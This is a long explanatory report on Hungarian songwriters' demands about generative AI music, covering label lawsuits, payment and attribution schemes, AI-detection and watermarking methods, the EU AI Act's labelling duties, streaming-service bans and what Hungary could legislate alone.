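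Sony still has not settled with Suno or Udio, and Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that it sued a second time in New York after a judge refused to let it expand its first case. Universal and Sony claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train even v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). On 30 October, Suno asked for a pause in the labels' second suit, which covers more than 60,000 recordings, until the court decides on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, 2026, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*).

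### Do musicians get a share?

The labels say their deals with AI companies do pay musicians. Universal's agreement with Udio covers songs as well as recordings, and Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* predicts that it will bring income to both artists and songwriters. But the amounts are secret. In Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, confirmed that the company shares revenue with rights holders but declined to give the terms. Products built around individual artists, who would choose to take part and be paid, do not exist yet. Constantin concludes that artists must wait for such a product to get their money, while the labels get theirs now.

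The American Federation of Musicians, whose members include session players, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026. It claims that the labels licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians, and that the labels' union contract requires payment for new kinds of use. Universal replied that this requirement applies only when another union agreement already sets a rate for the new use. A Universal spokesperson also said that the company's AI licences ensure that artists and songwriters are paid, PYMNTS reports. Warner called the lawsuit an improper attempt to influence wage negotiations. Both labels have asked the judge to dismiss the case.

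Artists' and managers' organisations from many countries, including Hungary, published an open letter that same month. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) describes two practices they object to. Labels and publishers write to tell artists that they will be included in AI deals unless they object, and they make broad AI clauses a condition of signing new contracts. The organisations want active consent for each specific use and want to know the exact percentages that go to the creator, the label and the AI company.

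Their complaint about the letters resembles the manifesto's complaint about EU law. The letters treat a musician who doesn't reply as having agreed, just as EU law allows text and data mining of a songwriter's work unless the songwriter opts out. The Danish Artists' Union and the Danish Musicians' Union have reserved their members' generative AI rights with every Danish record company, so the companies now have to negotiate with the unions. EJI, which began inside a trade union federation, could try something similar.

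Most Hungarian musicians will earn little from the private deals. A band signed to Warner may earn something, depending on its contract, and an independent band that distributes its songs through TuneCore can opt in to Suno's new products. But a songwriter whose works only Artisjus licenses has no part in a deal between an American start-up and a record company.

Tóth doubts that the labels understand the problem at all. He told Népszava in June that they reminded him of record companies in the early days of the internet, which thought the answer was to sell copy-protected CDs and didn't see that people no longer wanted discs.

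The labels' licences don't remove the saving that worries him, because a share of revenue can't replace a composer's fee when the AI product is a hundred times cheaper. Suppose a composer would charge 1,000 euros for the music to a commercial, but an advertising agency makes it with a 10-euro subscription instead. If the generator's owner passes on 30 per cent of that, rights holders receive 3 euros between them.

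Tóth's comparison is a little unfair to the labels, though. Suno has also limited how many songs its subscribers can download each month and promised to add watermarks. Such limits make it harder to flood streaming services, while payment alone would not. They don't help the composer who lost the commercial, because the agency needs only one download.

### What a Hungarian licence might bring in

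Suppose a music generator has 100,000 subscribers in Hungary, each paying 10 euros a month, and Artisjus licenses it at GEMA's rate of 30 per cent. The number of subscribers and the price are invented. The service earns 12 million euros a year, and Artisjus receives

100,000 × 10 × 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 million euros.

At 370 forints to the euro, this is about 1.3 billion forints, less than a quarter of the loss that ProArt forecasts for 2028. If the 10 euros include Hungary's 27 per cent VAT and the licence applies to income excluding VAT, the payment drops to about 2.8 million euros.

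The price is realistic, since Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and over 300 million dollars in yearly revenue, or around 12 dollars a month per subscriber. The figure of 100,000 subscribers is generous, because that is almost one in twenty of Suno's paying subscribers worldwide. With 10,000 Hungarian subscribers, the licence would yield 360,000 euros.

GEMA's 30 per cent also covers only composers, lyricists and their publishers. Performers and labels would want their own payments, and the company running the generator couldn't pay 30 per cent to every group. Some of Artisjus's money would also go abroad. If Hungarian authors received 54 per cent of it, as they did of Artisjus's distributions in 2019, they would share 1.9 million euros. An equal split among the 13,800 authors paid that year would give each about 140 euros.

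### Whose songs shaped the result?

An equal division would satisfy few members, but the alternatives give very different results. Suppose the generator learned from 20 million songs. A pop songwriter wrote five of them, all hits, which account for 1 per cent of all radio and streaming plays. A choral composer wrote 500 pieces, which account for 0.01 per cent.

If Artisjus divides the 3.6 million euros equally among the songs in the training data, each song earns 18 cents. The pop songwriter gets 90 cents and the choral composer gets 90 euros. If it divides the money in proportion to plays, the pop songwriter gets 36,000 euros and the choral composer gets 360. Neither method measures how much the generator relied on each person's music. When a user asks for a choir, the choral pieces presumably influence the output more than the hits do.

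Researchers use the term "training data attribution" for working out which songs in the training data influenced a model's output. The most direct test of a song's influence is to train the model twice, with and without that song, and compare what the two versions produce. Testing 20 million songs this way would take 20 million extra training runs, so researchers look for shortcuts.

In 2025, Woosung Choi and colleagues at Sony AI tried a method for identifying which training recordings influenced a piece of AI-generated music. They adjusted a text-to-music model so that it "unlearned" the piece, then checked which training recordings it had become worse at reproducing. Those recordings had presumably contributed most to the piece. The method needs far less computing power than retraining the model, but it only estimates influence.

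A method that takes less computation is to compare the generated song with the training recordings and pay the songwriters and performers of the closest matches. But resemblance is poor evidence of influence, because a generated song may sound most like one that the developer never used for training.

STIM's licence requires an outside attribution provider. Its preferred one, Sureel, has software that works while the AI model is being trained. The software learns numbers that help it estimate, as a percentage, how much each training example influenced a result. STIM says this makes it possible to trace each generated song back to the human works behind it. But a developer has to build the software in from the start, so it can't divide money from existing models.

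Even an exact test of removing songs one by one would miss what they contribute together. If the generator learns the same chord progression from 100,000 songs, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each song has no measurable influence, even though the generator could not have learned the progression without them. The standard solution in economics is the Shapley value, which averages a song's contribution over all possible combinations with the other songs. It gives the group its full credit but needs even more training runs than removing songs one by one.

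Songwriters have never had perfect attribution. Artisjus already uses estimates to divide the money from cafés, and it could divide AI income the same way, perhaps paying more for songs that a generated track closely resembles. Artisjus's elected delegates would have to choose the formula, and pop songwriters and choral composers would probably vote for different ones.

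## Can listeners be told whether a recording was made by people?

The manifesto's fourth demand is that songwriters, performers and the public should be able to tell whether a recording was made with real human participation or is only an imitation. Software can already identify many fully generated songs, and EU law now requires music generators to mark what they produce. But listeners may still see no label, because the mark only has to be readable by machines. The demand also relies on a clear division between the two kinds of recording, which some of the biggest AI-related hits of 2026 don't fit.

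### A Hungarian hit

On 7 September 2026 the Hungarian news site Index reported from a Budapest conference that a Hungarian AI song had become a worldwide hit and upset the music industry (Lendvai, 2026). The headline, *Teljesen felbolygatta a zeneipart a magyar AI-dal, amiből világsláger lett*, did not name the song, which was almost certainly "Movin' To The Sun".

The song began with Bernadett Gángó, who uses the stage name Imael Angel. She writes spiritual lyrics and turns them into music with AI, according to RTL.hu's *Feltöltötte AI-jal készült dalát a TikTokra, egy hét múlva világhírű DJ kereste* (2026). The French DJ Hugel noticed her song on TikTok and contacted her a week later. He made his own version with Ultra Naté, the American singer known for the 1990s house song "Free", and that version became the hit.

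At the end of July, the Dutch station Radio 538 made "Movin' To The Sun" its dance record of the week. Its introduction, *Hugel ft. Imael Angel & Ultra Naté met Movin' To The Sun* (2026), praised Ultra Naté's "iconic" voice and did not mention AI. Cantor's *HUGEL, Imael Angel & Ultra Naté's "Movin' To The Sun" Earns #1* (2026) reported that the song reached number one on the Mediabase dance radio chart on 24 August. By late October it had 207 million plays on Spotify and had spent weeks in the German top ten. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Housemusik in den Charts* (2026) found that some people online called it the late-summer hit of the year, while others thought it the most irritating music since the invention of the loudspeaker.

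Gángó's original combined her words with generated music, but it is harder to tell which parts of the hit version were made by people. Ultra Naté is credited as the singer, but Walsroder Zeitung heard a tinny sound, hissing and unusually sharp "s" sounds in the vocal, which it considered typical of AI voices. This is weak evidence, because heavy processing can do the same to a human voice. The newspaper also found the lyrics suspiciously simple, but dance music had simple lyrics long before AI. It is unclear whether Hugel kept any generated sound from the TikTok version or re-recorded everything.

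If he recorded everything again, people made every sound, but the tune may still have come from software. If he kept the generated vocal and mixed Ultra Naté's voice with it, the recording is part human and part generated. Either way, neither of the manifesto's two categories would describe the song well.

### Human songs with generated voices, and the reverse

The South Korean song "The Adult I Dreamed Of", released under the name Meomuru, topped the Top 100 of the streaming service Melon on 13 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), two producers planned, wrote and edited the song but used Suno for the vocals. A lyricist might reasonably call it a human song with an unusual instrument, but a singer would call it an imitation because nobody sang.

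"Through My Soul" is an AI-generated single credited to Enlly Blue, an invented artist with six albums. The composer Adrian Younge thought it sounded constructed instead of performed, so he had his band and the singer Loren Oden perform it live, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul" as Industry Grapples With* (2026). A recording of their version would be performed entirely by people, but the composition would still be largely AI-generated.

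The manifesto's wording does not settle such cases. The Hungarian text printed by Ancsy uses the word *közreműködés*, which means participation or contribution, and sets no minimum. The word could cover anyone who rewrites one line of a generated lyric, but a strict reading might exclude a singer-songwriter who used AI for the drums. A label that named the generated parts, such as "AI vocals" or "AI-generated tune", would give listeners more information than a single label for the whole song. It would also suit Artisjus and EJI, whose members contribute different parts.

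### Asking the uploader

The simplest way to get such a label is to ask whoever releases the song. A musician or record company ticks boxes on the distributor's form for the parts made with AI. The distributor sends the answers to the streaming services with the title and the songwriters' names, and each service decides whether to display them. In September 2025 Spotify said it would support an industry standard for these disclosures, developed by the data organisation DDEX. The standard has separate entries for vocals, instruments and post-production, so it could describe the Korean song accurately.

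Of the available methods, only a declaration can show how the work was divided between people and software. For example, a producer might use a generator to make ten melodies and then rewrite the best one. The producer would know this, but nobody could work it out from the finished recording.

The weakness is that people can lie or keep quiet about using AI. Listeners who heard snippets of "Rubberz", a synthpop song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, suspected before its release that it was made with AI. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) describes months of controversy before a Treblo executive appeared to confirm this. By then the song had entered the Hot 100, the main American singles chart.

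The more a label harms musicians, the more tempted they are to leave their use of AI undeclared. If declared songs disappear from playlists or charts, musicians who declare honestly lose listeners to those who don't. A declaration system therefore needs a way to check at least a sample of the answers.

The boxes also need definitions. The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts as copyright rules struggle to keep* (2026) reports that South Korea had no clear copyright rules for AI music, and that a new registration plan was withdrawn after 22 days.

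### Marks added by the generator

A generator can mark a song before the user ever receives the file. One method is signed metadata, which works roughly like a seal on a letter:

1. The generator's software calculates a short code from the contents of the audio file. Any change to the audio would produce a different code.
2. It writes a statement, for example that a certain service generated the song on a certain date, and attaches the code.
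3. It signs both with a secret digital key that only the company has.
4. A streaming service checks the signature with a matching public key, recalculates the code and sees whether the file is still the one the generator produced.

A valid signature is strong evidence, and the signed statement can contain useful details about what the AI did. But anyone can remove the signature. Converting the song to another format often deletes the metadata by accident, and a new recording made from a loudspeaker never contains it.

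A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the sound. Google's SynthID, for example, converts audio into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies sound at each moment. It adds a faint pattern to the spectrogram, then converts the spectrogram back into audio. Listeners should not notice the pattern, but a detector designed for it can find it even after ordinary compression.

Watermarks can survive some editing but not all of it. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of attack in 109 configurations, and none withstood every distortion. Researchers at Sony AI reported the same year that neural codecs, programs that compress audio with a neural network, were particularly destructive. These codecs rebuild the sound from a compact description and tend to discard anything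 a listener would not miss, including a good watermark.

A user who wants to hide a song's origin therefore has a good chance of succeeding. Marks still help identify songs from the many users who don't try, because most people who make a song with Suno and upload it the same day have no reason to run it through an obscure codec.

A missing mark does not prove that people made a recording. The song may have come from an old generator, from a free model whose user switched the marking off, or from a musician who re-recorded a generated tune. A mark can also mislead if a producer puts a watermarked vocal on a song otherwise made by people, because a detector might report "AI" for the whole song. The mark is best treated as evidence about a piece of sound rather than about the song's authorship.

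### Detecting AI from the sound

Detection needs no cooperation from the uploader or the company behind the generator. A developer collects human recordings and generated ones, usually converts them to spectrograms, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then gives each new song a score, and the streaming service labels songs above a chosen threshold as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more generated songs but also mislabels more musicians' recordings.

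Classifiers can identify AI-generated recordings because generators leave traces in the sound. Most generators work with a compressed description of sound, which their last layers expand into a full recording. Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer explained in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) that this expansion adds small, regularly spaced peaks to the frequency spectrum, at positions that depend on how the generator is built. A simple detector based on these peaks identified generated songs with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

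The same laboratory had warned a few months earlier against relying on such scores. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar and colleagues trained a classifier that was 99.8 per cent accurate under laboratory conditions. They then tried ordinary changes such as shifting the pitch or re-encoding the file, and some of these made it far less reliable. It also did badly on types of generator it had not been trained on.

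Tomasz Sroka and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Fake Music Detection Performance Under Audio Augmentations* (2025) that even light changes to the audio markedly reduced a leading detector's performance. *Melody or Machine* (2025) introduced a collection of more than 130,000 songs, with a separate test on unfamiliar generators. Its best detector scored 0.925 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed songs and false alarms. That score is good for research but poor for a service that intends to delete the songs it flags.

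Developers can update a detector to recognize a new generator's songs once they have collected enough of them. Deezer can do this more easily than a university because it receives huge numbers of AI-generated songs every day. But there is always a short delay, and the songs missed in the first weeks may be in people's playlists before the detector is updated.

There is less evidence from actual use. Almost a third of the artists whom SubmitHub's detector flagged denied using AI, but that gives only an upper limit on the detector's mistakes among those who answered, not its error rate. Partly generated songs are also harder to detect, because a generated voice in an otherwise human mix leaves weaker traces than a song that came straight from Suno.

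### How a good detector accuses thousands of musicians

Suppose a streaming service scans 10 million tracks, of which people made 8 million and generators 2 million. The detector catches 99 per cent of the generated tracks and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the human ones. It then flags

2,000,000 × 0.99 = 1,980,000 generated tracks and
8,000,000 × 0.005 = 40,000 human tracks.

Only about 2 per cent of all flags are wrong, but if each musician has ten tracks on the service and the errors fall on whole catalogues, the service has wrongly accused 4,000 people of passing off machine output as their own work. Errors may well cluster like this, because a musician who uses the same unusual microphone, synthesiser or mastering software on every record will leave the same misleading traces each time.

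The share of wrong flags also depends on what the service scans. If it runs the same detector on 10 million recordings from before 2015, when no service like Suno existed, it flags 50,000 tracks, all of them wrongly. The service could avoid these errors by excluding old recordings, but it would need to know when each one was made. Upload dates are a poor guide, because many Hungarian albums from the 1970s reached streaming services decades later.

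Raising the threshold until the detector wrongly flags only one human track in 10,000 would reduce such errors from 40,000 to 800, but the detector would miss more generated tracks. The tolerable number of mistakes depends on the penalty. A mistaken label is a nuisance if the musician can get it corrected within a day, but a deleted catalogue may cost them a month's income.

Musicians wrongly accused of using AI can often clear themselves with evidence that a detector doesn't analyse, such as early takes, separate tracks for each instrument or a video from the studio. EJI must already know who performed on a recording to pay them, so its data could help too. But someone who records alone at home and deletes old files will have less evidence than a band with a studio contract.

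Some companies prefer to certify human music. Played by Humans, a tool from the advertising agency TBWA\Chiat\Day, scans tracks for AI traces and gives a stamp to those that pass, according to ArtistDirect. It had scanned more than 1.6 million tracks by June 2026. This approach avoids accusing musicians of using AI, but the stamp still depends on a detector. It shows only that the detector found no known traces, so a generated song that has lost its traces could also get a stamp.

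### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the people or businesses that use them.

Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI produced or altered them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The Act does not specify a technology, but a first draft of the European Commission's code of practice, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single method is sufficient.

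The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. Software that removes hiss from Lovasi's vocal would normally be exempt, unlike software that replaces his voice with a generated one.

Users must disclose AI-generated or AI-altered audio only if it is a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't have to disclose anything.

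If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the Act still requires the user to disclose the generated content, but only in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A musician who releases a parody with a cloned voice could mention the clone in the credits or the description instead of interrupting the song with a warning.

Most AI-generated songs are not deepfakes in this sense. If a user asks Suno for a ballad without naming an artist and uploads it under an invented name, the song imitates no existing person. Suno must mark the file, but the uploader doesn't have to tell anyone that the song is AI-generated. A cloned Vera Tóth single would need disclosure. The fake Kistehén albums probably would too, if a court accepted that they falsely appeared to be the work of an existing band.

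Article 50 also does not oblige a streaming service that only hosts a song to look for the generator's mark or show it to listeners. A song could therefore reach listeners with no visible label even if everyone involved had complied with the law. To meet the fourth demand, someone would have to turn the machine-readable mark into text that listeners can see.

The main duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Ancsy (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that Hungary's science and technology minister had confirmed a few days earlier that a significant part of them would take effect on that date. The July amendment to the Act gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but it did not postpone the users' duty to disclose deepfakes.

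Suno's v6 models came out on 9 September, after the cut-off, so the duty arguably applied to them from launch, though Suno could answer that it had only updated an existing service. The Act does not require anyone to mark the tens of millions of generated songs already online. Streaming services that want to label those songs have to rely on detection or on the uploaders' honesty.

### Labels, bans and charts

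Streaming services have gone further than the Act requires, but in different ways. Deezer began labelling fully generated music in 2025, using its own detector, and since October 2026 its users have also been able to filter such tracks. Spotify relies more on what artists and labels disclose. In April 2026 it introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge to help listeners find human artists, ArtistDirect reports. The badge applies to the artist rather than to individual recordings, so a verified singer could still have used a generated backing track.

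Tidal took the strictest approach of the three. On 24 November, Euronews' *A Tidal streamingóriás kitiltja a mesterséges intelligenciával generált zenéket az iparági méltányosságért* (2026) reported that the service had taken steps to ban and remove up to 29 million AI-generated songs. Tidal expects artists and fans to welcome the decision. If one removal in a thousand were a mistake, up to 29,000 human recordings would disappear. Tidal's appeals procedure will therefore matter as much to musicians as the accuracy of its detection.

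Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from artists, had already banned music made wholly or substantially with AI in January 2026. The Korean hit is a useful test of how these rules treat a song between the two categories:

| | Rule on AI-generated music | Human lyrics with a generated voice |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels fully generated tracks and does not recommend them | May escape the label |
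| Spotify | Shows AI credits supplied by labels and distributors | Labelled if the uploader declares it |
| Tidal | Bans and removes it | Depends on where Tidal draws the line |
| Bandcamp | Bans it if AI made all or a substantial part | Probably banned |
| Australian charts | Exclude it | Depends on how much human work they require |

Official charts have also begun to exclude AI music. Euronews' *Ausztrália kitiltja az MI-generált zenét a hivatalos slágerlistákról* (2026) reported on 25 August that Australia had barred it from its charts. In January, Sweden's record industry had kept the song "Jag vet, du är inte min" off the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The people behind the song said that experienced songwriters had made it, using AI as a tool.

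The large record companies want such rules elsewhere. According to PCGURU's *Zene lenne a kiadók füleinek, ha kizárnák az AI-t a slágerlistákról* (2026), they want charts to admit only songs that were lawfully made and count as genuinely human work, though they don't ask for a total ban on AI. Requiring songs to be lawfully made would let the labels use AI themselves while keeping out songs from generators that trained on their recordings without a licence.

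Charts can apply a rule about human work more fairly than streaming services can. A chart with 100 places needs to examine perhaps a few dozen new songs a week. Its staff can ask for the studio files, talk to the producer and listen to the singer, which nobody can do for 29 million tracks. But listeners don't see a chart's decision while they are playing a song, so excluding songs from charts does little to meet the manifesto's demand.

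### Can people hear the difference?

The best-known figure suggests that listeners can't recognise generated music themselves, which would make labels matter more. In a survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos in November 2025, 9,000 people in eight countries listened to three tracks, and 97 per cent failed to tell which were fully generated.

Three tracks cannot establish ArtistDirect's claim that 97 per cent of listeners are unable to tell human and machine-made recordings apart. If passing the test meant judging all three tracks correctly, listeners who could not hear the difference and guessed would have passed one time in eight, or 12.5 per cent of the time. Only 3 per cent passed, so something in those particular tracks must have misled listeners, for instance a human recording that sounded artificial.

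*Echoes of Humanity* (2025), by Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues, used a better method, in which listeners heard one human song and one made with Suno and had to pick the generated one. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. When the songs were similar in style, they were right about two thirds of the time. People apparently find it easier to hear what is wrong with a generated rock song when they can compare it with a human one. Many said they had listened for oddities in the voice and the sound quality.

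People rarely get to make such comparisons in everyday life. Someone who hears a song at a hairdresser's or on a playlist has no human version to compare it with and is probably not listening for clues. Generators have also improved since those tests, so the figure of two thirds is more likely to be too high than too low for songs from late 2026. The signatories are therefore right that audiences cannot protect themselves by listening.

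### Do labels change what people play?

In the 2025 Deezer survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 40 per cent of streaming users said they would skip such songs. In practice, people often follow through less than their survey answers suggest.

Experiments suggest that the effect of labelling music as AI-made depends on the kind of music. In *AI composer bias* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Shank and colleagues told some participants that a piece was by a person and others that it was by an AI. Participants liked classical music less when they thought an AI had composed it, but what they were told made no difference to how much they liked electronic music. A label might therefore put listeners off a generated string quartet more than a generated dance track, though the participants rated short excerpts rather than choosing music to play at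 home.

The 2026 hits are at least consistent with the result for electronic music. "Movin' To The Sun" was still in the German top ten two months after RTL.hu reported its AI origins, although few German listeners will have seen a Hungarian television report. The Korean case is stronger evidence because the publicity was local. Articles about the generated voice were appearing by mid-October, when "The Adult I Dreamed Of" was at number three on Melon, and a month later the song was number one. The Straits Times found listeners divided, with some asking for clearer labels. The controversy may have attracted listeners, and nobody knows how the song would have done with a human singer.

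However, a newspaper article differs from a label beside the play button. Streaming services could measure the label's effect by showing it to a random half of their users and comparing how often each group skipped, saved or repeated the same songs. Deezer also doesn't recommend the songs it labels, which probably reduces plays more than the labels do, so its current figures can't isolate the labels' effect.

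## What can Hungary legislate on its own, and what has followed the manifesto?

The manifesto's signatories say Hungary can still address the harm from generative AI at national level. This is true of imitation, partly true of income and transparency, and mostly untrue of AI training, because EU law already determines when developers may copy music. Hungary has not yet acted even where it is free to do so. By early December 2026, two months after the manifesto was published, no minister or political party was known to have replied to it.

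### What EU law leaves to Hungary

Most EU copyright law consists of directives, which member states must write into their own laws, while the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly. National parliaments can mostly decide for themselves on subjects that neither EU copyright law nor the AI Act covers, such as a person's right to their own voice.

| Demand | Who decides | What Hungary could do alone |
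|---|---|---|
| Permission for training | The EU sets the main rule | Make it easier to opt out and to prove that a developer used a song |
| No imitation of named artists | Mostly Hungary | Protect voices against cloning |
| Income from generated music | EU law leaves some room | Charge for its use, or attach conditions to state grants |
| Transparency for listeners | The EU for AI companies, with room for national rules on users | Make record companies and radio stations disclose generated songs |

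### Training

Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive requires every member state to provide a copyright exception for text and data mining, which applies unless rights holders have opted out. Under Article 25, a member state may allow more copying, within the limits of older EU copyright rules, but not less. If the exception covers the training of generative AI, the Hungarian parliament would therefore break EU law by replacing the opt-out with a requirement for prior permission.

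The Court of Justice has been strict about national departures from the common rules. In 2019 it ruled that Germany could not keep a copyright exception that was missing from the EU's list. The case concerned the German producer Moses Pelham, who had looped two seconds of rhythm from a Kraftwerk track, and Germany's own rule on free use might have protected him. Germany had allowed more copying than EU law permits, while Hungary would be allowing less. Hungary would still have an even weaker case, because the mining exception is compulsory and most of the older exceptions are optional.

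A Hungarian law requiring permission might still work for a while. In a dispute between a band and a developer, the developer generally can't use an EU directive to override a clear national law. But the European Commission could take Hungary to court, and the developer could claim damages from the Hungarian state. The government has little reason to invite a dispute with the Commission now. Daily News Hungary reports that the government has submitted a bill needed to obtain EU funds, as part of an agreement between Prime Minister Péter Magyar and the Commission's president.

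Smaller measures would be safer. Hungary could set up a public register in which Artisjus and EJI record their members' opt-outs in machine-readable form, though the Court of Justice would ultimately decide whether an entry was a valid opt-out. Hungary could also adopt a presumption of use like the one French senators have proposed, because rules of evidence are largely a national matter.

The same directive allows extended licences, like those Artisjus already grants, where asking every author for permission would be impractical. Such a licence covers use only within the country. It would make Hungarian music easier for developers to license, but would not force those who don't want a licence to pay.

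Hungary would need to persuade other countries to change the directive in order to meet the manifesto's first demand in full. The Commission is due to review the directive no earlier than June 2026, and a Hungarian minister would vote on any amendment. Songwriters would also get most of what they want, without a new Hungarian law, if the ruling in the Like Company case is that the mining exception does not cover generative AI.

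### Imitation

No EU directive covers personality rights, so Hungary could extend its Civil Code to cover digitally imitated voices at any time. On 8 October 2026, the day the manifesto came out, Euronews' *Dánia törvényjavaslatot nyújt be az emberek arcának és hangjának védelmére* (2026) reported that the Danish government was already introducing a bill to protect people's faces and voices against deepfakes.

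EU law limits the duties Hungary can impose on companies. Under the e-commerce directive, an online service mainly follows the law of the member state where it is established. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in Ireland. Hungary would therefore have trouble requiring Spotify, a Swedish company, to check every upload for voice clones, but it could let Vera Tóth sue whoever released a clone of her voice.

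That directive does not protect a company established only in the United States. But the AI Act is meant to create a single European market for AI systems, and its preamble rules out national restrictions on their development, marketing and use unless the Act itself allows them. A Hungarian ban on generators that can imitate a singer would look like such a restriction. A law that gave the singer a legal claim when somebody used her voice would be much easier to defend.

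### Income

EU law has no rule on payment for AI-generated music, but it does make a Hungarian levy on AI training difficult. The preamble to the 2019 directive advises member states not to provide compensation for uses under the text and data mining exceptions, because the harm to rights holders would be minimal. A developer would cite this against any such levy. Artisjus could answer that the drafters had scientific research in mind when they called the harm minimal, and that a preamble is not binding. Both arguments are reasonable, and the EU Court of Justice would probably have to settle the matter.

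Belgium's experience suggests how long that can take. In 2022 Belgium gave authors and performers a right, which they could not sign away, to payment from streaming services. Spotify, Google, Sony and others challenged the law, and in 2024 the Belgian Constitutional Court sent the Court of Justice a long list of questions about it.

This objection would be weaker against a charge on playing generated music, because the charge would not depend on how the developer had trained the generator. However, Hungary could not reserve the money for Hungarians. When the singer Phil Collins tried to stop the sale of an unauthorised concert recording in Germany, German law gave him less protection than it gave German performers. In 1993 the Court of Justice ruled that a member state could not discriminate in this way against citizens of other member states.

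The Hungarian state could also attach conditions to its own spending. The manifesto, in the text Ancsy printed, calls for action by the whole of society as well as for legislation. Parliament subsidises films and concerts, and it could require producers who receive film grants to hire a human composer. This would protect composers' fees as well as their royalties in the part of the market that Artisjus considers most exposed. It would not help composers of advertising jingles, whose customers receive no grants.

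### Transparency

Article 50 of the AI Act fixes the duties of companies that provide generators but expressly allows further national transparency rules for the people and businesses that use them. Hungary could therefore require a record company to disclose that a song it releases is fully generated, even when the song is not a deepfake. Népszava's *Új uniós AI-szabályok* (2026) reports that the Commission has designed icons for voluntary use.

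Requiring foreign streaming services to display the disclosure would raise the same difficulty as requiring them to look for clones. Hungary would also normally have to send draft rules for online services to the Commission and wait at least three months before adopting them.

Hungary has much more freedom with its own radio stations. Its Media Act already requires most of them to devote at least 35 per cent of their music time to Hungarian music. Parliament could exclude fully AI-generated songs from this quota and require stations to identify them on air or on their websites. The exclusion would address the manifesto's complaint about dilution. Stations would probably have to rely on declarations from record companies to know which songs are generated.

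### What Italy did alone

Italy has tested how far a member state can legislate on AI by itself. Its Law 132 of 2025, the first general AI law passed by an EU country, took effect on 10 October that year. Most of it concerns other fields, such as health, work and public administration, but it made four changes that matter to musicians.

Italian legislators added the word "human" to the first article of Italy's copyright law. Copyright now covers works of human creativity, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual effort. European courts already required human creativity, so the change mostly clarified existing law.

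The second change is a new article on training, which confirms that the existing exceptions let people copy works for text and data mining with AI, including generative AI, if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders can still opt out. Italy moved in the opposite direction from the manifesto's first demand, because developers can now cite an Italian statute that mentions generative AI by name.

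The Italian parliament also made it a crime to break the mining rules, for example by copying songs for AI training after a valid opt-out. The fine starts at 51 euros and normally goes no higher than 2,065, far too little to deter a company the size of Suno. A conviction could still help a songwriter who then sued for damages.

The last change helps performers most. Anyone who harms a person by publishing images, video or a voice that they have falsified with AI faces one to five years in prison, if that person did not consent and the publication was likely to deceive. This might cover a fake single released under a living singer's name, but it would not cover an openly labelled clone.

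Italy's law gave songwriters no new right to payment and set no general requirement to label generated songs. Italy made its own rules mainly where the EU had left it free to do so, and on training it repeated the EU rule. A Hungarian law could do more than the Italian one on income and labelling, but the Italian example does not support the idea that a single country can require permission for all training.

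### The new government's programme

The signatories addressed the government of Péter Magyar's Tisza Party, which had replaced Viktor Orbán's government only a few months earlier, in the spring of 2026. Zoltán Tarr runs the ministry responsible for social relations and culture (Német, 2026, *A kormány megvonná az MMA-tól a jogot*). Zoltán Tanács is responsible for science and technology, and Márta Görög is minister of justice. A law that met all four demands would probably involve all three, because it would combine cultural policy, the AI Act and changes to the Civil Code and the Copyright Act.

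In June, Bálint Ruff, the minister heading the Prime Minister's Office, submitted the legislative programme for the autumn session. According to Dömös, it described 83 planned bills in 16 pages. Daily News Hungary called it one of the most extensive in years and listed a wealth tax, changes to schools and Hungary's accession to the European Public Prosecutor's Office among its main items.

The cultural plans in that summary concern institutions and grants. The government wanted to break up a centre that manages several national museums, reform the National Cultural Fund and create an independent heritage authority. CMS's *Hungary’s legislative agenda targets cyber security, digital regulation and electronic communication* describes five technology bills on communications data, cybersecurity, innovation, public data and children's use of devices. The government wanted parliament to adopt them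 in December.

None of these three summaries mentions a copyright reform. They cover only part of the programme, so a less prominent bill could still amend the Copyright Act. But a reform on the scale the musicians want would probably have been noticed. The closest item is the bill on manipulative AI content, which might cover some cloned voices.

Parliament began a two-day extraordinary sitting on 1 December with cultural bills on its agenda. A news agency report published by infoGyőr (2026) lists bills on the independence of museums, the end of fixed book prices, the National Cultural Fund and the first names that parents may register, but it does not mention AI or copyright.

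The bill on the National Cultural Fund would end the privileged position of the Hungarian Academy of Arts in distributing grants and increase the share of money awarded through open applications. For a contemporary composer who earns little from royalties, that may matter more in 2027 than anything the manifesto asks for, though it does not address the manifesto's complaint about generative AI.

### What happened to the manifesto

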